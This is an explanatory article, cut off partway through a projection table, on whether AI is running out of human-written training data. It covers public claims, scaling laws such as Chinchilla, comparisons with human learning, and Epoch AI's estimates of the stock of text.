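# Is AI running out of human-generated training data?

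## What does it mean to say that AI is running out of human data?

A large language model, the kind of computer program that powers chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict text. It is one type of prediction system, a program that developers train to fill in missing or upcoming data, such as the next word of a sentence or a hidden patch of a photograph. At first, a language model learns mostly from things people wrote, such as web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Developers have improved each generation of models partly by training it on more text than the last, and since about 2022 researchers, executives and journalists have warned that the text is running out. They mean different things by this, and at least one of them thinks it hardly matters.

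### How a language model learns from text

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark, and on average it is about 0.8 of an English word. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the actual next token, and repeats this billions or trillions of times.

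If, for simplicity, each word is one token, a half-trained model that has read "She poured the milk into her" might give "tea" a probability of 0.30, "coffee" 0.25, "cup" 0.10 and "trumpet" one in a million, with the remainder spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the next word is "coffee", the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, compared with 13.8 for "trumpet". The model's loss is the average of this error over a large body of text, and lower is better. No model can get the loss down to zero, because people's sentences aren't fully predictable, and this one could just as well have ended in "tea".

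The training program then calculates which way to move each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make "coffee" a little more probable. A large model has many billions of parameters. Each moves by a tiny amount, after which the 0.25 may have become 0.26 and the error on this token 1.35. In practice, the program averages over a large batch of text before each adjustment. Nobody enters facts about hot drinks by hand, but predicting the end of a sentence about milk takes some knowledge of what people put milk in, and predicting the last line of a proof takes some mathematics, so a model learns a good deal else as it gets better at prediction.

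Nobody has to label the text, because each prediction can be checked against the token that actually comes next. This makes training on trillions of tokens practical. It also makes the supply of human writing important, since each token gives the model one prediction to learn from and developers want text it hasn't already trained on.

This first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Reinforcement learning depends more on having tasks and a way to score them than on having text to imitate, so a shortage of human writing affects pretraining first.

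Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* compares the training data of two older models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Google's DeepMind later trained Chinchilla, which has only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many. Chinchilla did better, which gave developers a good reason to look for more text.

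### Who has said that the data are running out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one of the early warnings. In July 2023 he told an interviewer from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that developers were "running out of text" and that their way of training chatbots was "starting to hit a brick wall". In an email to Business Insider for *Generative AI tools are quickly 'running out of text'* (2023), he cited as evidence unconfirmed reports that OpenAI had bought text from private sources. Russell called a lack of good public text "the natural inference" but acknowledged that there could be other explanations. Private archives may be better than the open web, and OpenAI, which faced lawsuits that summer over its use of other people's writing, had a reason to buy licensed text.

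Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, also reasoned from a rumour. In a 2025 episode of the bank's *AI Exchanges*, the host asked whether AI might run out of data, and he replied, "We've already run out of data." He pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had surprised the industry by building its model for less money. One big hypothesis, he said, was that DeepSeek had trained against another model. Even if that is true, it's weak evidence of a shortage, because learning from a finished model would save just as much money if human text were unlimited.

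Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2024 that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", according to a report from The Verge that Low (2024) reposted. He argued that computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines, but the data do not grow because "we have but one internet". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* also reports that he called pretraining data the fossil fuel of AI.

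Taken literally, the premise is false, since people add to the internet every day. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts the doubling time of the world's data at three to four years, though that figure presumably covers far more than text. Sutskever's argument depends only on the weaker, more plausible claim that developers' demand for text grows faster than people write. The comparison with fuel is also imperfect, because burning oil destroys it, while a book used to train one model can be used again to train the next. Only the supply of unused text can run out. Sutskever's conclusion was narrower than "peak data" suggests. He thought existing data could still take AI further, but he expected "pre-training as we know it" to end, with agents and synthetic data (text that models or other programs produce) to come next.

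Elon Musk made the strongest claim, saying in an interview streamed on X in January 2025 that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened "basically last year". He meant the whole internet, all books and every interesting video. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, reports no study or figure from Musk to support the claim, which is hard to believe as stated. Raphael agrees that the data have run out, but says in the same *AI Exchanges* episode that companies still hold a lot of data that nobody has harnessed. Musk's claim can only be true of some smaller pool, such as text that anyone can download.

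Rogelberg and Business Insider both set these statements beside forecasts by Epoch AI, a research institute, which makes the statements seem somewhat better supported. The reporters added the forecasts, and neither article shows Russell or Musk relying on them. O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, gives the range in the June 2024 version of the forecasts as 2026 to 2032.

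In *The intelligence explosion*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat (2025) warns that technology companies have built systems that are prone to error and that nobody can fully interpret. The title refers to the mathematician I. J. Good's old idea that a machine as clever as its makers could improve itself repeatedly, faster each time. Barrat picked out five main insights from the book for Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, and a lack of training data is not among them. He did call AI "a hungry beast" in WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), but he was talking about the size of data centres and a coming competition between people and machines for physical resources. In the same interview, he expected a machine that matches human intelligence to go on doubling its own intelligence within days or months. If Barrat and Musk are both right, such a machine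 would have to learn from something other than human text.

### Three claims in one

"AI is running out of human data" can mean any of the following:

- Language models use far more text than any person meets in a lifetime.
- They need, or soon will need, more text than people can produce.
- The shortage will hold AI back.

The first claim can be true while the other two are false, though people easily move from the first to the last. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for eighty years would read about 3.5 billion words, so Chinchilla's training text would fill more than 300 such lifetimes. Yet an early estimate from Epoch AI, which Understanding AI also reports, put the stock of high-quality text at roughly 9 trillion words, about eight times what Chinchilla used. The model had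 used far more text than anyone could read, but plenty was left, and a shortage of text wasn't holding anyone back.

Comparing a training set with what one person can read can show that models use more text than a person, but showing that they need more than people can produce requires a comparison with what billions of people have written. That second comparison changes with the date. On these figures, three doublings of Chinchilla's training set would have used up the whole estimated stock.

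A shortage of text would slow AI down only if nothing else could replace the missing text and developers couldn't find ways to get more from the text they have. Rogelberg quotes Tamay Besiroglu, one of the people behind Epoch AI's forecast, as saying that developers who run into limits on data can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling up has probably been the most important way of making models more capable. The World Economic Forum reports experts as saying that the lack of data will "significantly hamper" the growth of AI.

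Others agree that data is running short but don't think the shortage will hold AI back. Asked whether it would restrain the technology, Raphael said "No, I don't think so", and pointed to the unlimited amount of data that computers can now generate and the unused data inside companies. According to Rogelberg, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the company would run out of content, but that "you should be alright" once a model could write good training data of its own. Even Russell, who warned of a brick wall, still expected AI to replace people in many jobs that consist of taking in and producing language.

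If Anyone Builds It's *But won't we run out of data*, a page from the online companion to a book warning against superhuman AI, also points out that people learn from far less data than models do. Learning on that little is therefore possible, and a shortage would slow AI only until somebody invents more data-efficient methods. This seems right, but it doesn't show when those methods will arrive, just as birds proved that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Sutskever has since moved towards the same diagnosis. In an interview reported by CTech, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations, and that more data or bigger computers alone won't fix this. If he is right, the way models learn is a deeper problem than the supply of text.

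"Hold back" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a shortage makes progress slower than it would have been with more text, or slower than it was before. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes 2025 as a year when only the first was true, because scarce high-quality internet text slowed progress but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. People who agree on the facts about 2025 can therefore still disagree about whether data held AI back.

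### Quantity, quality and coverage

The word "data" is also ambiguous, because developers can have too little of it in different ways. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes between quantity, quality and coverage, and credits this breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

Developers are short of quantity when they need more of a kind of data they already have, such as articles like those on Wikipedia. They are short of quality when their data teach the right skill but at too low a level. For example, a training set may contain plenty of school mathematics but lack careful step-by-step solutions to hard problems, written by experts. Developers are short of coverage when their data don't show a skill at all. Forethought's example is a financial model in a spreadsheet. A training set may contain thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how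 analysts build them, including what they enter first, which figures they check and what they discard.

These shortages need different remedies. Another trillion words from the web would add quantity but do little for quality if most of it were advertising copy. It also wouldn't supply the missing steps behind the spreadsheet, because nobody wrote them down. Removing poor text improves the average quality of the data but leaves less of it.

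These distinctions make the public statements look less alike. Sutskever's remark that there is only one internet is about quantity. Russell's inference concerned "high-quality public data", so he could be right even if the web were growing quickly. The unused company records Raphael mentions might add coverage, since they come from work that the public web documents poorly. This is partly why he can say that the data have run out and still be relaxed about it.

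One of the more worrying versions of the argument also concerns coverage rather than the amount of text on the internet. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* considers AI research itself, which draws on skills such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are worth pursuing and running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. The article argues that even a great leap in sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) would not be enough, because the data don't exist. Forethought replies that a learner as efficient as a human would need only as many examples as a human does, and that developers could gather those in a few months.

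## Why do AI systems need so much more text than a person?

Developers decide how much text to use partly with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its parameters, training tokens and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training). These formulas explain why training sets grew from billions of tokens to trillions. They don't explain how people learn from so much less text, but they are strong evidence against the idea that people need less text simply because the brain is a bigger model.

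### From large models to large training sets

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls smoothly as models, training sets and compute grow. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% when text and compute weren't the limit. Larger models were also more sample-efficient, meaning they reached a given loss after fewer tokens than smaller ones.

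This suggested that developers should spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. On Kaplan's figures, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely did this. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and in the next two years other companies built models of up to 530 billion parameters without using any more text than that.

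Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they used the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Gopher is the fairer comparison, because Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3.

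Hoffmann and colleagues partly attribute their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller as training nears its end. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and measured losses partway through. A model measured in the middle of a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short training runs looked less useful than they were. Later studies, reviewed in *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), traced the disagreement to other details, including how the two teams counted parameters and operations.

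### What the Chinchilla formula contains

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula, in which L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants they published are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the part of the loss that even a perfect predictor couldn't remove. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18% on (geometric) average. A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. B/D^β, the text term, is the extra loss from having learned from a limited amount of text, with each token read once. Putting the three models into the formula gives the following:

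| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The GPT-3 row is approximate because the constants come from DeepMind's text, and OpenAI used its own. Gopher's shortage of text added nearly five times as much to its loss as its shortage of parameters did. Chinchilla succeeded because it was a smaller model trained on more text. Shrinking the model raised the loss by about 0.03, but the extra text lowered it by about 0.09.

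Both terms shrink slowly. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are about one third, and finds that data from the Chinchilla experiments fit this well. With these exponents, halving the part of the loss above E takes eight times as many parameters and eight times as much text, or 64 times the compute. Halving it again takes another eightfold increase in text. This arithmetic largely explains why training sets are so large. According to Understanding AI, a language model often has to read thousands of documents on a topic before it starts to understand it, so developers use training sets large enough to repeat the important ideas many times.

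### How much text a given amount of compute calls for

Training compute depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. To predict one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

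Hoffmann's results also suggest a rule of thumb: a compute-optimal model, the one with the lowest loss for its training compute, gets about 20 tokens per parameter. So D = 20N, or N = D/20. Substituting this into the equation for compute gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

D = √(20C/6)

Chinchilla's compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9×10²³ FLOP, and for that compute the formula gives 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount Chinchilla was trained on. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues use the same equation in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), an Epoch AI forecast. The 2024 revision considers a training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which its median projection reaches in 2028. For that run, 20C/6 is about 1.67×10²⁹ and its square root is about 4.1×10¹⁴, so a compute-optimal model would need roughly 400 trillion tokens and have about 20 trillion parameters.

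Because the text needed grows as the square root of compute, a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the text. The 5×10²⁸ FLOP run would still need 290 times Chinchilla's text, for about 85,000 times its compute. If Kaplan had been right that tokens need to grow only as the 0.27 power of compute, the same increase in compute would have multiplied the text by about 21, to some 30 trillion tokens. Much of the worry about running out of data therefore dates from Chinchilla.

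Compute-optimal training isn't always the best use of money, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, a practice known as overtraining.

Suppose a developer overtrains by a factor of five, using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. If training compute (C) is fixed, the product of parameters (N) and tokens (D) is fixed too, so D rises by a factor of √5, about 2.24, and N falls by the same factor. At 5×10²⁸ FLOP, the model would have about 9 trillion parameters and would need √(100C/6), or about 910 trillion, tokens.

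Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model needs about 55% less computation to run, while the part of the loss above E rises by less than 4% if both exponents are a third. Villalobos and colleagues consider fivefold overtraining a reasonable guess for leading models, and note that smaller ones are overtrained much more. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version is overtrained by about 10 times and the 8-billion version by nearly 100. Developers therefore use some of their text to save on running costs, and they could use less if text became scarce.

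### What later work has revised

The constants published for Hoffmann's formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while two other methods in Hoffmann's paper gave about 20. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants for publication had made the error worse.

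That correction restored support for the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, but other work suggests that the best ratio varies. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays stable, so a model whose tokens cover longer stretches of text needs fewer of them. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a finding from DeepSeek's researchers that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text, so better text can make up for having less of it.

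Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, change the formula itself. Measurements on two large sets of training runs show that increasing parameters and text together helps more than the separate gains would suggest, whereas in Hoffmann's formula the benefit of extra text doesn't depend on the size of the model. Their version is L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, with k between about 0.3 and 0.45 on their main data. It predicts loss better, especially for models trained on very little or very much text for their size. On one set of runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, and on the other it rises. When extrapolated to ten times the compute of the first set, the old and new formulas give optimal ratios that differ about tenfold.

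This sort of disagreement is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that choices about how to train the models and fit the curves can lead to significantly different conclusions.

An error in the ratio changes the estimate of 400 trillion tokens less than proportionally, because the text needed depends on the square root of the ratio. A tenfold error changes the estimate by a factor of 3.2, to about 130 trillion or 1,300 trillion. This is a wide range, but developers need more text as compute grows at either end of it. Even in the set of runs where the best ratio falls as compute grows, the text needed still rises at roughly the 0.44 power of compute, much faster than Kaplan expected.

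### How much language a person takes in

In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. His total is consistent with the hourly rate, since 18 years at 14 waking hours a day is about 92,000 hours, which gives 184 million words, or 230 million tokens. If anything, his estimate is high. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites research that puts children's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 45 to 160 million tokens over 18 years.

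Patel says that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is true only towards the top of the range.

These ratios don't measure how much worse models are at learning, because models and people end up with different skills. Some of the extra text gives models broader knowledge than any eighteen-year-old has, since trillions of tokens cover case law, organic chemistry and software in dozens of programming languages. Models also didn't become worse learners when the ratio rose from 1,500 times a person's language input for GPT-3 to 7,000 times for Chinchilla. It rose because DeepMind found that training on more text made better use of its compute.

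Comparing a single skill avoids this problem. Patel points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience of how objects move, he estimates that the self-driving car companies Waymo and Tesla have needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years is about 80,000 waking hours, so his estimate implies that the companies used something like 80 million to 800 million hours of data. These figures depend on his rough ratio, but the gap would still be large if it were a hundred times smaller. He also notes that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to train AI systems for complex, open-ended tasks.

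Patel also explains why developers accept this. A person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. A model can do that reading quickly, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of later sessions.

### Models trained on child-sized text

The BabyLM challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, also makes the comparison fairer by giving models about as much language as a child gets. Its two standard tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. At 2 to 7 million words a year, the smaller limit is about 1.5 to 5 years of a child's exposure, and the larger one is at least 14 years. The organisers' 100-million-word collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. Since 2025, the rules have also capped the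 total number of words a model sees in training, counting repeats, at ten times its track's limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced an additional track for 2026 that covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

On 8 September 2026 the top entry on the public leaderboard for 10 million words scored 42.25, averaged over nine measures. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe how Qiushi Engine, an automated research system from Zhejiang University, developed it. The best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The average mixes very different tests, so it says little on its own, and the separate scores of the two Qiushi models and the eight best rivals are more revealing:

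- When choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, the models were right 67% to 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.
- On questions about where objects end up after several moves, they scored between 17% and 29%. In the 2025 version of this test there were five possible answers, so guessing would give 20%.
- On everyday physical common sense, such as what one can use an object for, they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing gives 37.5.

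A model trained on 10 million words learns a fair amount of grammar but almost no common sense about the physical world. This alone doesn't show that children learn better, because a three-year-old couldn't take a written test.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) wanted to test models by giving them instructions or examples in a prompt, rather than training them further for each task, but the models had been trained on too little data to learn reliably this way. They cite earlier work that found that the internal mechanisms for learning from a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 12 to 25 times Patel's estimate of a person's total language input, and people can follow a new instruction long before they are eighteen. This is evidence that models need more language data than people do to acquire a basic ability,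 not just specialist knowledge.

Children also get feedback, which a fixed collection of text can't provide. The 2025 competition therefore added a track in which a larger model could correct the model being trained or write text to suit it. Some entries beat the organisers' models, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track. Feedback from a larger model, at least in the forms tried so far, doesn't enable models to learn from as little text as children do.

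### Evolution and the senses

People may not start from scratch. On this view, billions of years of evolution were a kind of pretraining, so it's unfair to compare a child's few years of learning with the training of a model that begins with random parameters.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. The genome actually holds about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has roughly three billion letters and each is one of four possibilities, or two bits. It can pass on some finished skills, since a foal can walk within hours of birth, but not trillions of separately learned numbers. Patel thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and goals of the learning process, and that the equivalent of training happens during life.

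Evolution could still be part of the explanation. If it found a better way of learning, that would explain why people need so little text, but the gap would be just as large. Patel adds that prior training can't account for how differently people and models learn later. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but a model that has already read trillions of tokens still needs a great many expert examples to master a new skill. This slightly overstates the contrast, since a trained model can often use an unfamiliar language from a manual in its prompt, though it doesn't retain what it learned that way.

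Children also take in more than language. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would reduce the gap between a person and a leading model to roughly a thousandfold. This estimate is much less certain than the one for words because it depends largely on how one chooses to convert sights and sounds into tokens.

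Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that people could do without sensory experience altogether, because a blind child still hears and touches things. He also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count, and a child in a signing household sees language all day.

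Experiments with images haven't settled the matter either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. A model described in a paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* beat earlier ones, but the paper confirmed that such models tend to do worse on tests of language alone. Current models evidently gain little linguistic skill from pictures. Children may gain much more from what they see, which would be another difference between how children and models learn.

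### Would a model as big as the brain need less text?

Models may also need more text because they are too small. Kaplan found that larger models need less text to reach the same performance. Patel estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. This explanation assumes that a synapse is comparable to a parameter.

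The Chinchilla formula makes it possible to work out how much text extra parameters could save. At the compute-optimal point, a small shift of compute from text to parameters neither raises nor lowers the loss. Increasing N by 1% cuts the size term by α%, and reducing D by 1% raises the text term by β%, so the two changes cancel when:

α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β)

The size term is therefore β/α times the text term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the text term. With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. The text term can then grow until it equals the old total, with no change in the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that this requires, then:

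B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann's exponents this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Patel rounds the saving to ten. Other fits give similar or smaller savings:

| Fit | α | β | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8 times |
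| Videau and colleagues, first set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, second set of runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The outer exponent k in Videau's formula makes no difference here, because equal loss still means an equal sum inside the brackets.

A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would save less text than this. With exponents of a third, a twentyfold increase from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters cuts the text needed by a factor of about four. Extra parameters would help overtrained models more, since they start with too few. For a model overtrained by five times, unlimited parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of about 20. But a person uses tens of thousands of times less language than a leading model, so even that saving would leave most of the gap.

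The derivation applies the formula to an infinitely large model, far beyond any that Hoffmann's team trained, and Videau's results show that the formula is least reliable when parameters and text are far out of balance. The derivation also assumes that a model reads each token once. Because it describes only one family of models, it can't show that size is unimportant in brains, which may learn by quite different rules. Still, the derivation makes it very unlikely that developers could reach human sample efficiency just by making current models bigger.

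Changing how models learn could save more text than adding unlimited parameters would. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods that raise the exponents. If β rose only from 0.366 to 0.40 and B stayed the same, a model could match Chinchilla's text term with about one eleventh of the text.

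## How much human text is there, and when could training use all of it?

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who published it in 2022 and revised it substantially in 2024. They compare the data stock, meaning all existing text that developers could train on, with the size of the largest training sets. Training sets are growing much faster than the stock, and they forecast the year when a single training run would use all of it. After that, developers could no longer enlarge training sets just by adding more public human text.

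### How much text is on the public web

Nobody has a count of the pages on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimate how many are in Google's index. They picked 100 words, from very common to rare, and measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should have about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

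They take the text on an average page to be about 7,000 bytes and a token to be about 4 bytes, which gives:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Because these inputs are uncertain, the model uses a range for each one, and the median of the results is 510 trillion tokens.

This may be too high. For the same words, Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used. The pages may also be shorter than the 7,000 bytes, or 1,750 tokens, that they assume. Their own sample of 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb averages about 640 tokens, though some of the difference is presumably menus, cookie notices and other clutter that cleaning removes. On the other hand, Google doesn't index every page it visits, and its index may miss a lot of text from outside the West, where most new internet users live.

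To project the stock forward, Villalobos and colleagues assume that each internet user uploads a constant amount of text, so the total depends on the world's population and the share of it that is online. This fits the history of posts on the discussion site Reddit better than exponential growth does, but it doesn't fit Google's index, which has gone up and down over the past decade with no clear upward trend. Old pages may be vanishing about as fast as new ones appear, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be keeping its index to a fixed size to save money. Even if the stock grows by 7% a year, as the 2022 version of the paper estimated, training sets are growing much faster, more than doubling each year.

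### From raw text to useful text

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. They then adjust the stock upward, because a model can learn something from reading the same text more than once. In their 2024 summary, they say this multiplies the stock by 2 to 5. The effective stock is the amount of text after both adjustments.

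The (geometric) middle of the first range is 20% and that of the second is about 3.2, so:

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion tokens

The summary rounds the estimate to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This total includes repetition, since a model would read roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable text about three times.

The 2024 paper also has a chart that shows a stock of about 400 trillion tokens, and people sometimes quote that number instead of 300 trillion. The two figures are compatible because 300 trillion is the stock in 2024 and 400 trillion is the stock in 2028, when the median projection of training set size reaches it. Growth of about 7% a year would produce that increase. The larger number also matches the forecast's training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, for which a compute-optimal model needs about 400 trillion tokens.

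### Images, video and private messages

The effective stock counts only public text. Villalobos and colleagues made rougher estimates for other sources, treating one picture or one second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens. The figures below are not adjusted for quality or repetition.

| Source | Trillions of tokens | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | About 130 | 75 billion pages |
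| Indexed web | 510 | 250 billion pages |
| Closed platforms, such as Facebook | About 760 | Text on four platforms, scaled up by their share of web traffic |
| Messaging apps | Over 1,000 | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps |
| Indexed web, closed platforms and messages together | About 3,000 | High estimates for each |
| Images | A few hundred | A couple of trillion photographs a year for ten years |
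| Video | About 1,000 | YouTube uploads for ten years, scaled up by its share of traffic |

Some of these figures are little more than guesses. The one for closed platforms is an average of four estimates that run from 140 trillion, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. The figures for video and messages contain errors. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so at 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads should come to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper has 100 trillion. Correcting this raises the total for video to about 4,000 trillion. The paper also converts the 5.7 words of an average message into 4.5 tokens instead of about 7, so its figure for messages is too low.

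A second of video may not be worth 30 tokens of text to a language model, however. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that most of the useful information may be in the speech. In the 2022 version, they estimated that YouTube gains between 130 billion and 1.3 trillion spoken words a year. Ten years at the top of that range would be about 16 trillion tokens, or roughly one more Llama 3 training set. Video is therefore a small reserve if developers want it for the language, but it could be a very large one if models can learn about the physical world from the pictures and apply that knowledge elsewhere. People could also easily record more video. Manufacturers produced 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would capture about 200,000 times as much video as people upload to YouTube in a year.

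Private text is closer to what language models already use. In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined objects to Musk's and Sutskever's statements, pointing out that developers have built almost all of these models from the public web. That's a fair objection to the claim that all human data has been used up, but it doesn't mean that the rest is available. Villalobos and colleagues say that training on private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy. The messages also belong to competing companies, so no single developer could use them all, and they're probably worse training text than web pages.

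Even if a developer could get everything, the forecast date would not change much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that increasing the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens would delay it by about a year and a half.

### When the largest training sets could catch up

Villalobos and colleagues project demand in two ways. The simpler one extends the historical trend, in which the training sets of notable language models have grown about 2.4 times a year. The largest disclosed sets in 2024 had between 10 and 15 trillion tokens, and starting from there gives:

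| Year | Starting from 10 trillion | Starting from 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion | 15 trillion |
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 36 trillion |
| 2026 | 58 trillion | 86 trillion |
| 2027 | 138 trillion | 207 trillion |
| 2028 | 332 trillion | 498 trillion |

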